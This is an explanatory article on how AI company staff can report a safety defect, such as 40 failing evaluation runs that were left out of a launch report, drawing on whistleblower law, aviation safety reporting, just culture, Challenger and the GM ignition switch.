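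Even AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* predicts that employees will raise most AI risks internally first, because research and engineering depend on discussion and many concerns are less clear-cut than bribery or accounting fraud.

### Help for insiders who aren't ready to report

An employee may want to know whether a worry makes sense before telling anyone at the company. AIWI runs a service for this called Third Opinion. Insiders use a secure platform to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. They also help select the experts.

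In the invented case, the employee could ask an outside expert, "If test software records a crash as a failed answer, how could you tell the two apart from the logs?" The question names no company, model or colleague. The expert might reply that crashed runs usually end without any output from the model, so the employee would know to look for missing output. The expert couldn't say what happened in the 40 runs, because only someone inside the company can open those logs. A question about an unusual test may also reveal more than the employee intends, so it should describe the problem in general terms.

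Employees can also get legal and financial help. AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with nonprofits and with lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial support. The nonprofit Psst.org supports whistleblowers from the technology industry. Encode also refers readers to the Tech Worker Handbook and to a guide by the Government Accountability Project. An employee can read these guides before deciding what to do, preferably on a personal device.

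### Where the retaliation figures come from

The strongest support for this view seems to be a comparison in which people who report internally first face about 6.3 times the retaliation rate of everyone else. It rests on two figures that AIWI puts side by side for the share of people who reported internally first, 75% in successful SEC cases and 95% in retaliation cases. Both figures mean something narrower in their original sources.

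The 75% comes from the SEC's annual report for 2021. About 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that their superiors already knew, so the figure includes some people who told nobody at work. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, calculates that roughly 16 of about 65 insiders went to the SEC without reporting internally. The internal share was higher for 2012 to 2017, at nearly 83%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals*.

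AIWI credits the 95% to the SEC, but it does not appear to be SEC data. It matches a count in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. Kohn is the same Stephen Kohn, and his co-authors work at his firm. They read published decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two federal laws that protect people who report financial wrongdoing. The decisions found illegal retaliation in 19 cases, and in 18 of these (95%) the employee had reported only internally. The 5% in the comparison is the one remaining employee, who had reported both internally and to the government.

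In a larger set of 102 cases, Kohn and colleagues found that 91% of the employees had reported only internally, 4% had reported both internally and to the government, and 5% had reported only to the government. In total, 95% had told their employer. Most of these cases contain no finding that the retaliation was illegal.

The two sources still can't be compared directly. People who reported only internally make up 91% of the retaliation cases. Everyone who received an SEC award had reported to the SEC, so the award figures can't show how common internal-only reporting is. Comparing retaliation rates requires knowing what share of all people who report never tell their employer. If that share is *q*, and people who told their employer make up 95% of retaliation cases, their retaliation rate is 19*q*/(1 − *q*) times that of people who didn't.

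| Source for the share who never told their employer | *q* | Relative retaliation rate for those who did |
|---|---|---|
| SEC award recipients from inside, 2021 | 25% | 6.3 |
| SEC award recipients from inside, 2012–2017 | 17% | 3.9 |
| Break-even point | 5% | 1.0 |
| Ethics Resource Center survey | 2% | 0.4 |

The last row uses a nonprofit's survey, summarised in Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (2012). One in six employees had ever reported misconduct to an outside body, and 84% of those had tried the company's own procedures first. Only 2% went outside and never told their employer. If that 2% holds for reporters in general, people who told their employer suffered *less* retaliation than people who didn't. This result deserves little trust either, since it combines an employee survey with court records. But because the ratio falls from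 6.3 to 0.4 depending on the choice of base, an employee can't use it to judge which route is safer.

Asking people who have reported problems gives a better idea of the danger. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* describes a 2011 survey in which 22% of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. Nearly all of them had presumably told their employer, so the risk of reporting internally is roughly one in five. This is a serious risk, but far below the "almost certainly" of Whistleblower Network News. The survey is old, relies on workers' own accounts and covers many industries, so the rate at AI companies could be higher or lower. Court records would also miss much of what AI staff fear. One insider told AIWI that an official report would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

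Federal law forbids the SEC, with some exceptions, from disclosing information that could identify a whistleblower, so many people who report only to the SEC stay unknown to their employer and will never appear in a retaliation case. This secrecy is an advantage for employees of reporting outside the company, but an anonymous internal report can offer it too if the hotline works as the company claims.

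### What going outside first can cost

Suppose the employee reports the missing runs to a regulator and tells nobody at work. The SEC alone received more than 12,200 tips in fiscal year 2021, according to Cleary Gottlieb, and a faulty safety test isn't obviously a matter for a financial regulator. Whichever agency takes up the report will have to ask the company for the logs, and the model will almost certainly launch first. Meanwhile, the colleague who could have explained the exclusions in an afternoon doesn't know that anyone has questioned them.

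The agency may also be reluctant to take the case. The current US administration has generally reduced enforcement and given less weight to whistleblower awards, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), although the SEC and the Department of Justice have signalled that they want to police AI-related conduct.

Lawyers who write for whistleblowers don't all share Kohn's view. The law firm MoloLamken writes in *Do whistleblowers have to report internally first?* that internal reporting is often the "safest and most effective way" to stop misconduct and can make the employee more credible to the government later. Reporters' sources seem to agree in practice. A journalist at Transformer who has worked extensively with whistleblowers says that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before they came to the press.

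Employees can sometimes report both internally and to a regulator. The SEC may increase an award if the whistleblower reported internally first. The CFTC, the US commodities regulator, dates a report from the day the employee made it internally, if the employee also sends it to the agency within 180 days. An employee can therefore give the company the first chance to act without losing the earlier report date. These rules cover financial wrongdoing, but a rule like the CFTC's would suit AI safety defects, with a far shorter deadline.

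Reporting externally first makes the most sense when the launch committee already knows about the missing runs and plans to launch anyway, because the employee then isn't giving up a quick internal fix.

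## The case for reporting the defect without blaming colleagues

An employee who reports the missing runs to a manager or a regulator can describe the defect without accusing a colleague, for example by writing "Forty failing runs are missing from the total and I can't find out why" instead of "Someone hid 40 failures."

The third view favours the first wording for practical reasons as well as kindness. The person who knows most about a mistake is usually the one who made it. The colleague could explain the exclusions in a minute, but may not if they could lose their job for answering honestly. And if other engineers see the company punish the colleague for misreading a crash log, they will have a good reason to keep quiet about errors in their own tests, and the company may never learn of them.

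Most defects also have causes beyond one person. The colleague excluded the runs, but other people chose test software that lets one engineer drop results without a second signature. They also chose a report template that shows the failure rate without the number of exclusions. If the company replaces the colleague and changes nothing else, the next engineer can make the same mistake. The psychologist James Reason, who set out the first full theory of just culture in 1997, argued that people report errors only where they trust the organisation to treat them fairly.

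### How NASA collects other people's mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

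The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had a reason not to confess mistakes to the FAA, because it can suspend their licences. The FAA soon arranged for the reports to go to NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which has no such power. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. In a government filing, NASA says people trust it with their reports because it is independent of both their employers and the regulator.

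The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends in a form. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that somebody should deal with, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to the organisation able to fix it.
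3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous later. NASA can ask the reporter questions while it is confidential, and afterwards has no name to give if someone demands it.

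One pilot's account in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) illustrates what people will admit on these terms. The pilot had flown into controlled airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute without permission. The pilot blames their own loss of awareness and poor choice of route, but also the lack of any reply from controllers on that stretch of coast, where the pilot says radio reception has been bad for years. The pilot recommends installing a new transceiver on a nearby ridge. NASA doesn't verify such accounts. Still, a pilot defending against a charge would probably have left out their own mistakes, and an official looking only for someone to punish might have missed the radio problem.

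The regulator adds an incentive. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

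NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, and the FAA can act on anything it learns from another source. The waiver also covers only inadvertent conduct, so someone who was merely careless can't be sure of protection. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a note from the law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that a person's conduct was not deliberate but found that it was not inadvertent either, so the waiver did not apply.

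ASRS averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992, according to NASA. The total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Some of the growth comes from airlines forwarding reports from their own systems, so the monthly figure overstates how many people chose to write to NASA.

### Airline programmes and British rail

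Internal reporting at an AI company resembles an airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) more than it resembles the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), because in an ASAP the employer receives the report. The report goes to a committee with one member each from management, the employees' group or union, and the regulator. They try to reach a consensus on whether to accept the report and what to correct. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the regulator takes no action against someone whose report the committee accepts. The airline generally can't use the report to discipline the employee, though it can act on evidence it finds independently.

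The airline may reject a correction that the committee recommends, but the programme's manager has to record the reason. An AI company could adopt this arrangement without waiting for a law. An employee representative who sees each report and each refusal would protect staff better than another promise not to retaliate, because somebody other than management would know when the company retaliated.

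In Britain, rail staff can report a concern to CIRAS, a confidential service outside their employer. CIRAS passes the concern to the company without the reporter's name and sends back the reply. Rules and procedures were the most common theme at the start of the period that CIRAS's *Periodic insights 25/26* covers. One report described staff carrying out the same dispatching procedure in several ways. The company can fix that without knowing which dispatcher does what. In CIRAS's *Our members survey*, 79% of respondents from member companies agreed that the service brings up concerns they might otherwise miss. These companies chose to join CIRAS, so one would expect them to think well of it.

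### Blameless postmortems in software

AI engineers may already know a version of this practice from software companies such as Google and Etsy, where teams write a "blameless postmortem" after an outage. It sets out what happened, what contributed to it and who will make each repair. The writers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. If an engineer typed the wrong command, the writers also ask why the system accepted it.

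In a postmortem on the 40 runs, reviewers might ask why the test software didn't require a reason for each exclusion, and whether the person deciding what counted as a machine fault could see which runs had failed. As simple fixes, the company could print the number of excluded runs beside every failure rate and have someone sort the crashes before seeing the scores.

A website outage is obvious enough that somebody calls a postmortem, but nobody notices a wrong failure rate unless an employee speaks up. A company therefore has to hold postmortems for near misses too. Unlike the FAA, the team that writes a postmortem can't waive a penalty, and its members have only their managers' word that an honest account won't come up in a performance review.

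### Honest error, risky shortcut or recklessness

A just culture punishes some conduct, but not honest mistakes. A common way to tell the two apart, associated with David Marx, who brought just culture into healthcare, is to consider what the person knew and chose. The category doesn't depend on the resulting harm, because the same slip can cause a disaster one day and no harm the next.

| Conduct | What it would mean for the 40 runs | Usual response |
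|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The colleague read the logs and mistook genuine failures for crashes | Support the person and fix the confusing logs |
| Risky shortcut | The colleague assumed the runs were crashes and skipped the logs to save time, as others on the team do | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | The colleague knew that many of the runs might be genuine failures and dropped them anyway | Discipline |
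| Concealment | The colleague knew they were genuine failures and mislabelled them to get the model launched | Discipline, and a check of the person's other results |

A fifth possibility is that all 40 runs really were machine faults, in which case the colleague's only lapse was failing to document the exclusions.

Reason popularised the substitution test, which helps separate the first two rows from the others. The investigator asks whether a comparable colleague with the same training, tools, information and deadline would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job would repeat the mistake. The investigator must disregard what everybody learned later, which is hard once the correct failure rate is known.

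The company could actually run this test by giving three engineers the original instructions and the logs of the 40 runs, mixed with logs from other runs, and asking them to mark the machine faults. If two of the three mark most of the 40 as machine faults, the problem is probably in the instructions or the logs. If none does, the colleague has more to explain, although engineers who know someone is checking their work tend to take more care than a colleague with a launch five days away.

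The substitution test works badly when a whole team has picked up a bad habit. If every engineer drops awkward runs before a launch, any of them would have done what the colleague did, so they would all pass the test. That may be fair to each engineer, but the company then has a much larger defect than 40 missing runs. It should also apply the test to the manager who allowed the habit, comparing that manager with other managers.

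### When a report needs names

Under the need-to-know rule, an investigator should usually get the colleague's name because, to look into the missing runs, they have to know whom to interview and whose approvals to check. Anthropic asks for names in its policy for this reason, and an employee who leaves them out of a confidential report may only slow the investigation.

If a report names a colleague, it should include what the employee saw. "The exclusions were made from Sam's account on Tuesday" is better than "Sam removed the failures", because a script or another person might have used the account. Both are better than "Sam wanted to protect the launch", which is a guess about motive that the investigator can't check in a log.

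An employee writing to the whole team rarely needs to name a colleague. They can write, "The report covers 360 of the 400 runs. Does anyone know what happened to the other 40?" and whoever knows can answer. Asking the colleague privately first is often kinder and faster. An employee who has good reason to fear that the colleague would delete the logs should go to the investigator instead.

Public posts need names even less often, because readers can't interview the colleague or repair the test. The main exception is when a senior person's decision is itself a matter of public concern. When journalists reported that Sam Altman had signed a document containing OpenAI's equity terms, they could hardly have left out his name. This exception doesn't cover a test engineer who may have misread a log.

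On a small team, readers may still be able to identify a colleague whose name has been removed, just as they can identify an anonymous reporter. "The engineer who ran the biology evaluation" identifies the person as clearly as a name would. In a report with a wider audience, the employee can write "the team excluded 40 runs" and give the job title only in the confidential version.

### Fairness to the person named

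A colleague named in a report should hear the concern and answer it before anyone reaches a conclusion. The investigator can show them the exclusions and ask how they came about, without saying who noticed. The colleague may have an email from the infrastructure team confirming that a server failed that night, which would settle the matter.

If an airline employee's ASAP report points to a possible violation by a colleague who hasn't reported it, the committee may invite the colleague to file a report too. The committee considers that report on the same terms as the original, so the colleague still gets the benefits of owning up. If the colleague misses the deadline, the FAA can investigate the possible violation. An AI company could make the same offer with a deadline of a few hours, and an employee could make it informally by saying, "I have to raise this today. Do you want to do it, or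 shall I?"

The investigator should presume that the colleague made an honest error until there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption should not extend to the model. The launch committee should count the 40 runs as genuine failures, and work with the 12% figure, until somebody shows that the runs were crashes. If the committee gives the model the benefit of the doubt as well, it will be using fairness to an engineer as a reason to launch on a number nobody has checked.

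The presumption can weaken. One unexplained exclusion means little, but if the same person's exclusions have improved the results of four tests in a row, chance and confusion are poor explanations. Similarly, an ASAP committee can reject a report when the same person repeats a violation the committee has already tried to correct, and it can reopen a closed case if new evidence shows that it should have excluded the report.

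If the investigation clears the colleague, everyone who heard the suspicion should hear the result. If the colleague was named in a 200-person channel, the correction should be posted there, preferably by the person who made the claim, because a note in the compliance file won't reach the people who saw the accusation. Training that follows an honest mistake shouldn't count against the colleague later. The FAA tells airlines to keep corrective actions from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) out of personnel files and official training records.

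### Can blamelessness protect a manager who hides a defect?

Suppose the colleague excluded the runs because a manager told them to. A report that mentions only the missing runs may lead to a new template and a training session, but the manager could still give the same instruction before the next launch. People with authority benefit most from a rule against blame because they can describe their own decisions as process failures.

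The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) found that some committees treated the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under which airline employees report safety problems, as an amnesty. The rules excluded "intentional disregard for safety" but did not define it, so committees had to decide what it meant. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for the accident to be included in their airline's ASAP, and the committee accepted it. The regulator's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline, and he later gave the airline confidential information from a hotline complaint about the case.

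The auditors nevertheless opposed a return to relying mainly on fines and penalties. The FAA has since tightened the definitions. Its 2020 rules exclude knowing violations, intentional falsification and reckless conduct, which is defined as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. Mistakes and inadvertent omissions don't count as falsification. By this standard, a manager who knowingly had genuine failures relabelled as crashes would get no protection. The auditors had asked the FAA to exclude accidents too, but the rules still don't.

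It is also possible to be lenient with individuals and still hold the organisation responsible. After the El Paso accident, the pilots received warning letters, while FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. The NTSB named the airline's poor training of contract mechanics as a contributing factor. An investigation aimed at finding a pilot to blame might have ended before it reached the airline's part in the accident.

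A blameless report can still include decisions. If the manager wrote "drop the failures, we launch Friday", that message is evidence, and the employee should include it in a confidential report. The employee should not speculate about why the manager wrote it, because a manager can easily deny a motive but will find it harder to explain away a message and 40 missing runs.

These replies depend on who decides that conduct was reckless. An ASAP committee includes a regulator and usually an employee representative. At an AI company, the decision may fall to executives who work with the manager, or to a compliance department that may not be independent. Blameless reporting therefore suits the ordinary channel, where most defects come from mistakes. Once there is evidence that a manager knew about a defect and kept quiet, the report should name the manager and go to someone outside that manager's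 control.

### More reports, but fewer accidents?

The best evidence that people report more when they don't fear punishment comes from air traffic controllers. They used to file about 1% of all reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). After they got a non-punitive reporting programme, which sends copies to NASA, their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation. ASRS officials also found the reports more candid and detailed. However, some of the increase must come from the copying, and controllers' share was back below 4% in June 2026, when other groups were filing far more.

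A company that calls its process blameless can still lose reports if employees disagree with it about what counts as blame. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways ended their Aviation Safety Action Programs in disputes over how the airlines treated people who reported. Delta's pilots stopped theirs for similar reasons in December 2006 and did not restart it until January 2009. Many pilots regarded even extra simulator training as punishment.

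Reporters also want more than freedom from punishment. CIRAS's *Research investigates the reporting gap*, on why track workers report too little, lists it alongside simpler forms, updates for the reporter, and action on what people report.

It is much harder to establish whether more reports lead to less harm. The number of reports equals the number of mistakes multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose 1,000 mistakes happen in a year and people report 10% of them, or 100. If mistakes fall by a third and the share reported doubles, the count rises to about 133 even though the work has become safer. It would also rise to about 133 if the share stayed the same and mistakes grew by a third.

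People in aviation have interpreted both rising and falling report counts as possible signs of good safety. When reports rose in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When monthly ASAP reports from charter operators fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) listed better safety and lower participation among the possible reasons. The FAA says some people file partly to reduce their own culpability, though it believes this is becoming rarer.

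Specific repairs are easier to trace. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway. NASA also says that ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying has become safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without ASRS.

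Some hazards persist no matter how many people report them. The 2009 auditors saw the same problems and proposed remedies come back quarter after quarter. In August 2026 NASA published a report from a controller who begged for a review of one approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, where small planes cross the path of landing jets. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote.

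## Why defects are suppressed, and whether internal reports get them fixed

Controllers had reported the Teterboro problem for years, but it still wasn't fixed. Many other problems persist because nobody reports them. These two failures make each other worse, because people who see that reports don't lead to fixes stop writing them, and managers who receive few reports assume they have few defects.

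### Fear and futility

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 34 (85%) could remember feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They gave several overlapping reasons:

- 12 feared that people would label them as troublemakers or complainers.
- 11 feared damaging a relationship.
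- 10 thought that speaking up would make no difference.
- 9 feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion.
- 8 worried about harming somebody else.

The sample is small, and people don't always know why they kept quiet. Still, fewer than a quarter mentioned punishment, the problem that anti-retaliation rules address. The risk of punishment is real (roughly one in five in the 2011 survey of US workers), but removing it would leave most of the other reasons in place. An anonymous hotline can also protect a reporter's reputation and relationships, but it doesn't help someone who expects the report to be ignored. OpenAI sets no deadline for answering an AI safety concern, so its staff have little reason to expect a response.

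Whether employees speak up seems to depend a lot on their immediate manager. James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain for *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007). Employees spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas, partly because they felt safer doing so. The link was strongest among the best performers, so a dismissive manager may silence the people whose reports would be most useful. The survey can't rule out that managers instead become more open when their staff bring them good ideas.

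### How bad news gets softer on its way up

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they didn't cause it and nobody will punish them for it. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, describes an experiment in which participants learned that another participant should phone home about some news, either good or bad. They passed on the good news more readily and more completely than the bad news. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the "mum effect".

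Software projects have the same problem. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). They estimated that managers bias about 60% of their status reports, and that the bias is about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. These estimates depend on what managers were willing to admit, so the true share of biased reports could be higher.

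Even if each manager is unlikely to weaken a report, the combined risk can be large. Suppose a report passes through three managers, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it or toning it down. The chance that it arrives intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This can happen without anyone lying. The first manager changes "40 failing runs are missing and the rate could be 12%" to "there are open questions about the run totals", the second puts that on a list of minor items, and the third leaves minor items out of the summary for the launch committee. If each manager forwards the employee's original message along with the summary, the committee can still see the original figures.

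### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found higher rates of detected medication errors in hospital units with better leadership and closer working relationships. Amy Edmondson, who conducted the study, had expected good teams to make fewer mistakes. She surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals about leadership and teamwork, while investigators spent six months collecting error reports from staff and searching patients' charts. The detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days.

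She suspected that these units were better at admitting errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed staff. He found that they differed greatly in how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by error rate. In the less open units, nurses expected to be blamed or humiliated.

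Edmondson later studied this openness under the name "psychological safety", a team's shared belief that its members can take personal risks, such as admitting an error or asking a basic question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss their errors.

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not observe errors that nobody detected. But her result should worry any executive who compares teams by the number of defects they report. If one evaluation team at an AI company reports 30 faults in a year and another reports three, the second team may have better tests, or its engineers may be afraid of their manager. An executive who praises the second team without finding out why it reported fewer faults teaches the first team to report less. A just culture addresses part of this fear.

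### How warning signs became normal at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a July 1985 memo that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

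In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concludes from NASA's records and her own interviews that staff mostly followed the safety rules. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. The first O-ring damage, in 1981, surprised the engineers. They analysed it, decided that the joint had enough margin, and flew again. When later flights came back with similar damage, the engineers regarded it as expected, and accepting worse damage then took only a small change in their standard. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

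An AI company could repeat the process within a few launches. Suppose a committee accepts a model that gives harmful answers in 1% of tests. The next model does so in 2%, which the committee calls broadly in line with the last one, and the one after that in 3%. Each increase looks small compared with the previous launch, but the rate has tripled. A limit set before the committee sees any results would expose the drift.

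On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion with their own staff, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that people looking for a link with temperature had compared only the flights with damaged rings. These flights had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so no pattern stood out. With all the flights included, the pattern was obvious:

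| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a 0.5 per cent chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after the accident. The undamaged flights were as informative as the damaged ones, and leaving them out hid the danger, much as leaving out 40 failing runs hides a model's failure rate.

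Boisjoly blamed Thiokol's managers for giving in to NASA, their customer. His explanation is compatible with Vaughan's, because years of accepting O-ring damage had given the managers a respectable reason to approve the launch NASA wanted.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. In 2014, GM counted 13 deaths from the defect, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

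GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His team interviewed more than 230 people. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) sets out the history:

- **2002:** The engineer responsible for the switch approved it although it fell short of GM's own specification.
- **2004–2005:** Employees, customers and journalists reported that cars were stalling. Engineers classified this as a problem of customer convenience, and closed one review because no solution offered an "acceptable business case".
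- **2006:** The same engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, so his colleagues couldn't tell that anything had changed.
- **2007:** A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash linked the switch to the failed airbags. GM had his report in its files, but its investigators didn't use it.
- **2013:** An expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a crash compared old and new switches and discovered the change.
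- **2014:** GM recalled the cars.

Much of the harm came from treating the switch defect as a "convenience" problem. This let GM's engineers weigh the cost of a fix against its benefit, whereas a safety problem would have required urgent action. Valukas found that they chose the label partly because they didn't realise that turning the switch off would also turn off the airbags. Their mistake in 2004 was honest, but GM kept the label as people died.

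The matter went through a long series of committees, and Valukas could not identify anyone responsible for deciding it. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the job was someone else's.

GM also trained its staff to write cautiously. According to Valukas, the training suggested "issue" or "condition" in place of "problem", and "does not perform to design" in place of "defect". The US road safety regulator later published a list of 69 words and phrases that GM had told engineers to avoid in a 2008 presentation. The list included "safety", "serious", "defect" and "Challenger", along with terms that don't belong in an engineering report, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". A company can reasonably ask engineers not to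 exaggerate in documents that may end up in court, but telling them to avoid the word "defect" makes it harder for them to alert a busy manager to one.

Some staff stopped taking notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. One employee told Valukas he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so. GM paid for the report, and Valukas's law firm had represented the company before, which is a reason to be cautious about his conclusion that the top executives didn't know of the defect. There is less reason to doubt the details that embarrassed GM.

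### What hotline records show about lawsuits

The Challenger and General Motors cases are memorable because they ended badly. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examines a broader sample of more than a million hotline records from the hotline provider NAVEX, covering about a thousand US public companies. It compares how heavily employees used each company's system with the lawsuits and settlements that followed.

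Companies whose employees made more internal reports tended to have less legal trouble later. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Welch and Stubben associated an increase of one standard deviation in the use of internal reporting systems with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one whose employees report more than those at five in six other companies.

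This is the best large-scale evidence that internal reporting helps, but it doesn't prove that reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may have both a trusted hotline and few lawsuits because its managers are competent. Stubben and Welch could adjust for features such as size and profitability, but not for everything that makes a company well run. An early report might also reduce settlements by giving lawyers time to prepare a defence, even if nobody fixes the problem.

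The study's measures also have little to do with AI safety. Employees use hotlines heavily for complaints about colleagues and working conditions, and lawsuits are a poor sign of defective models, since people harmed by a defective model may never learn what caused the harm. All the companies in the study were customers of NAVEX, which benefits from evidence that hotlines work. An AI company could produce better evidence by promoting its hotline in some randomly chosen teams before others, then comparing how many defects each group found before launch and how many appeared afterwards.

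The study offers modest encouragement to an employee deciding whether to report. The companies that use internal systems most have fewer lawsuits, which one would not expect if those systems existed only to bury complaints. The study is little help in predicting whether a particular report will get a test repaired.

### What insiders and prosecutors said about AI companies in 2026

The evidence from AI companies is thinner. In 2026 it included a resignation essay, two lawsuits and a news report that relied on unnamed staff. No court or independent investigator has confirmed these sources' central claims about how the companies treat warnings.

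David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in late 2026 and argued in an opinion essay in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards as problems emerge, an approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a disaster.

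Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. This sounds more like futility than fear. Press accounts of the essay don't mention a specific defect that he reported and managers ignored, so it is weak evidence about what happens to individual reports.

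OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson could accept this and still object, because a company that pauses after something goes wrong is relying on fixing problems as they arise.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He alleges that he repeatedly complained about weak safeguards on the chatbot Grok, and that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders. He also alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway", according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired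 for raising safety concerns*.

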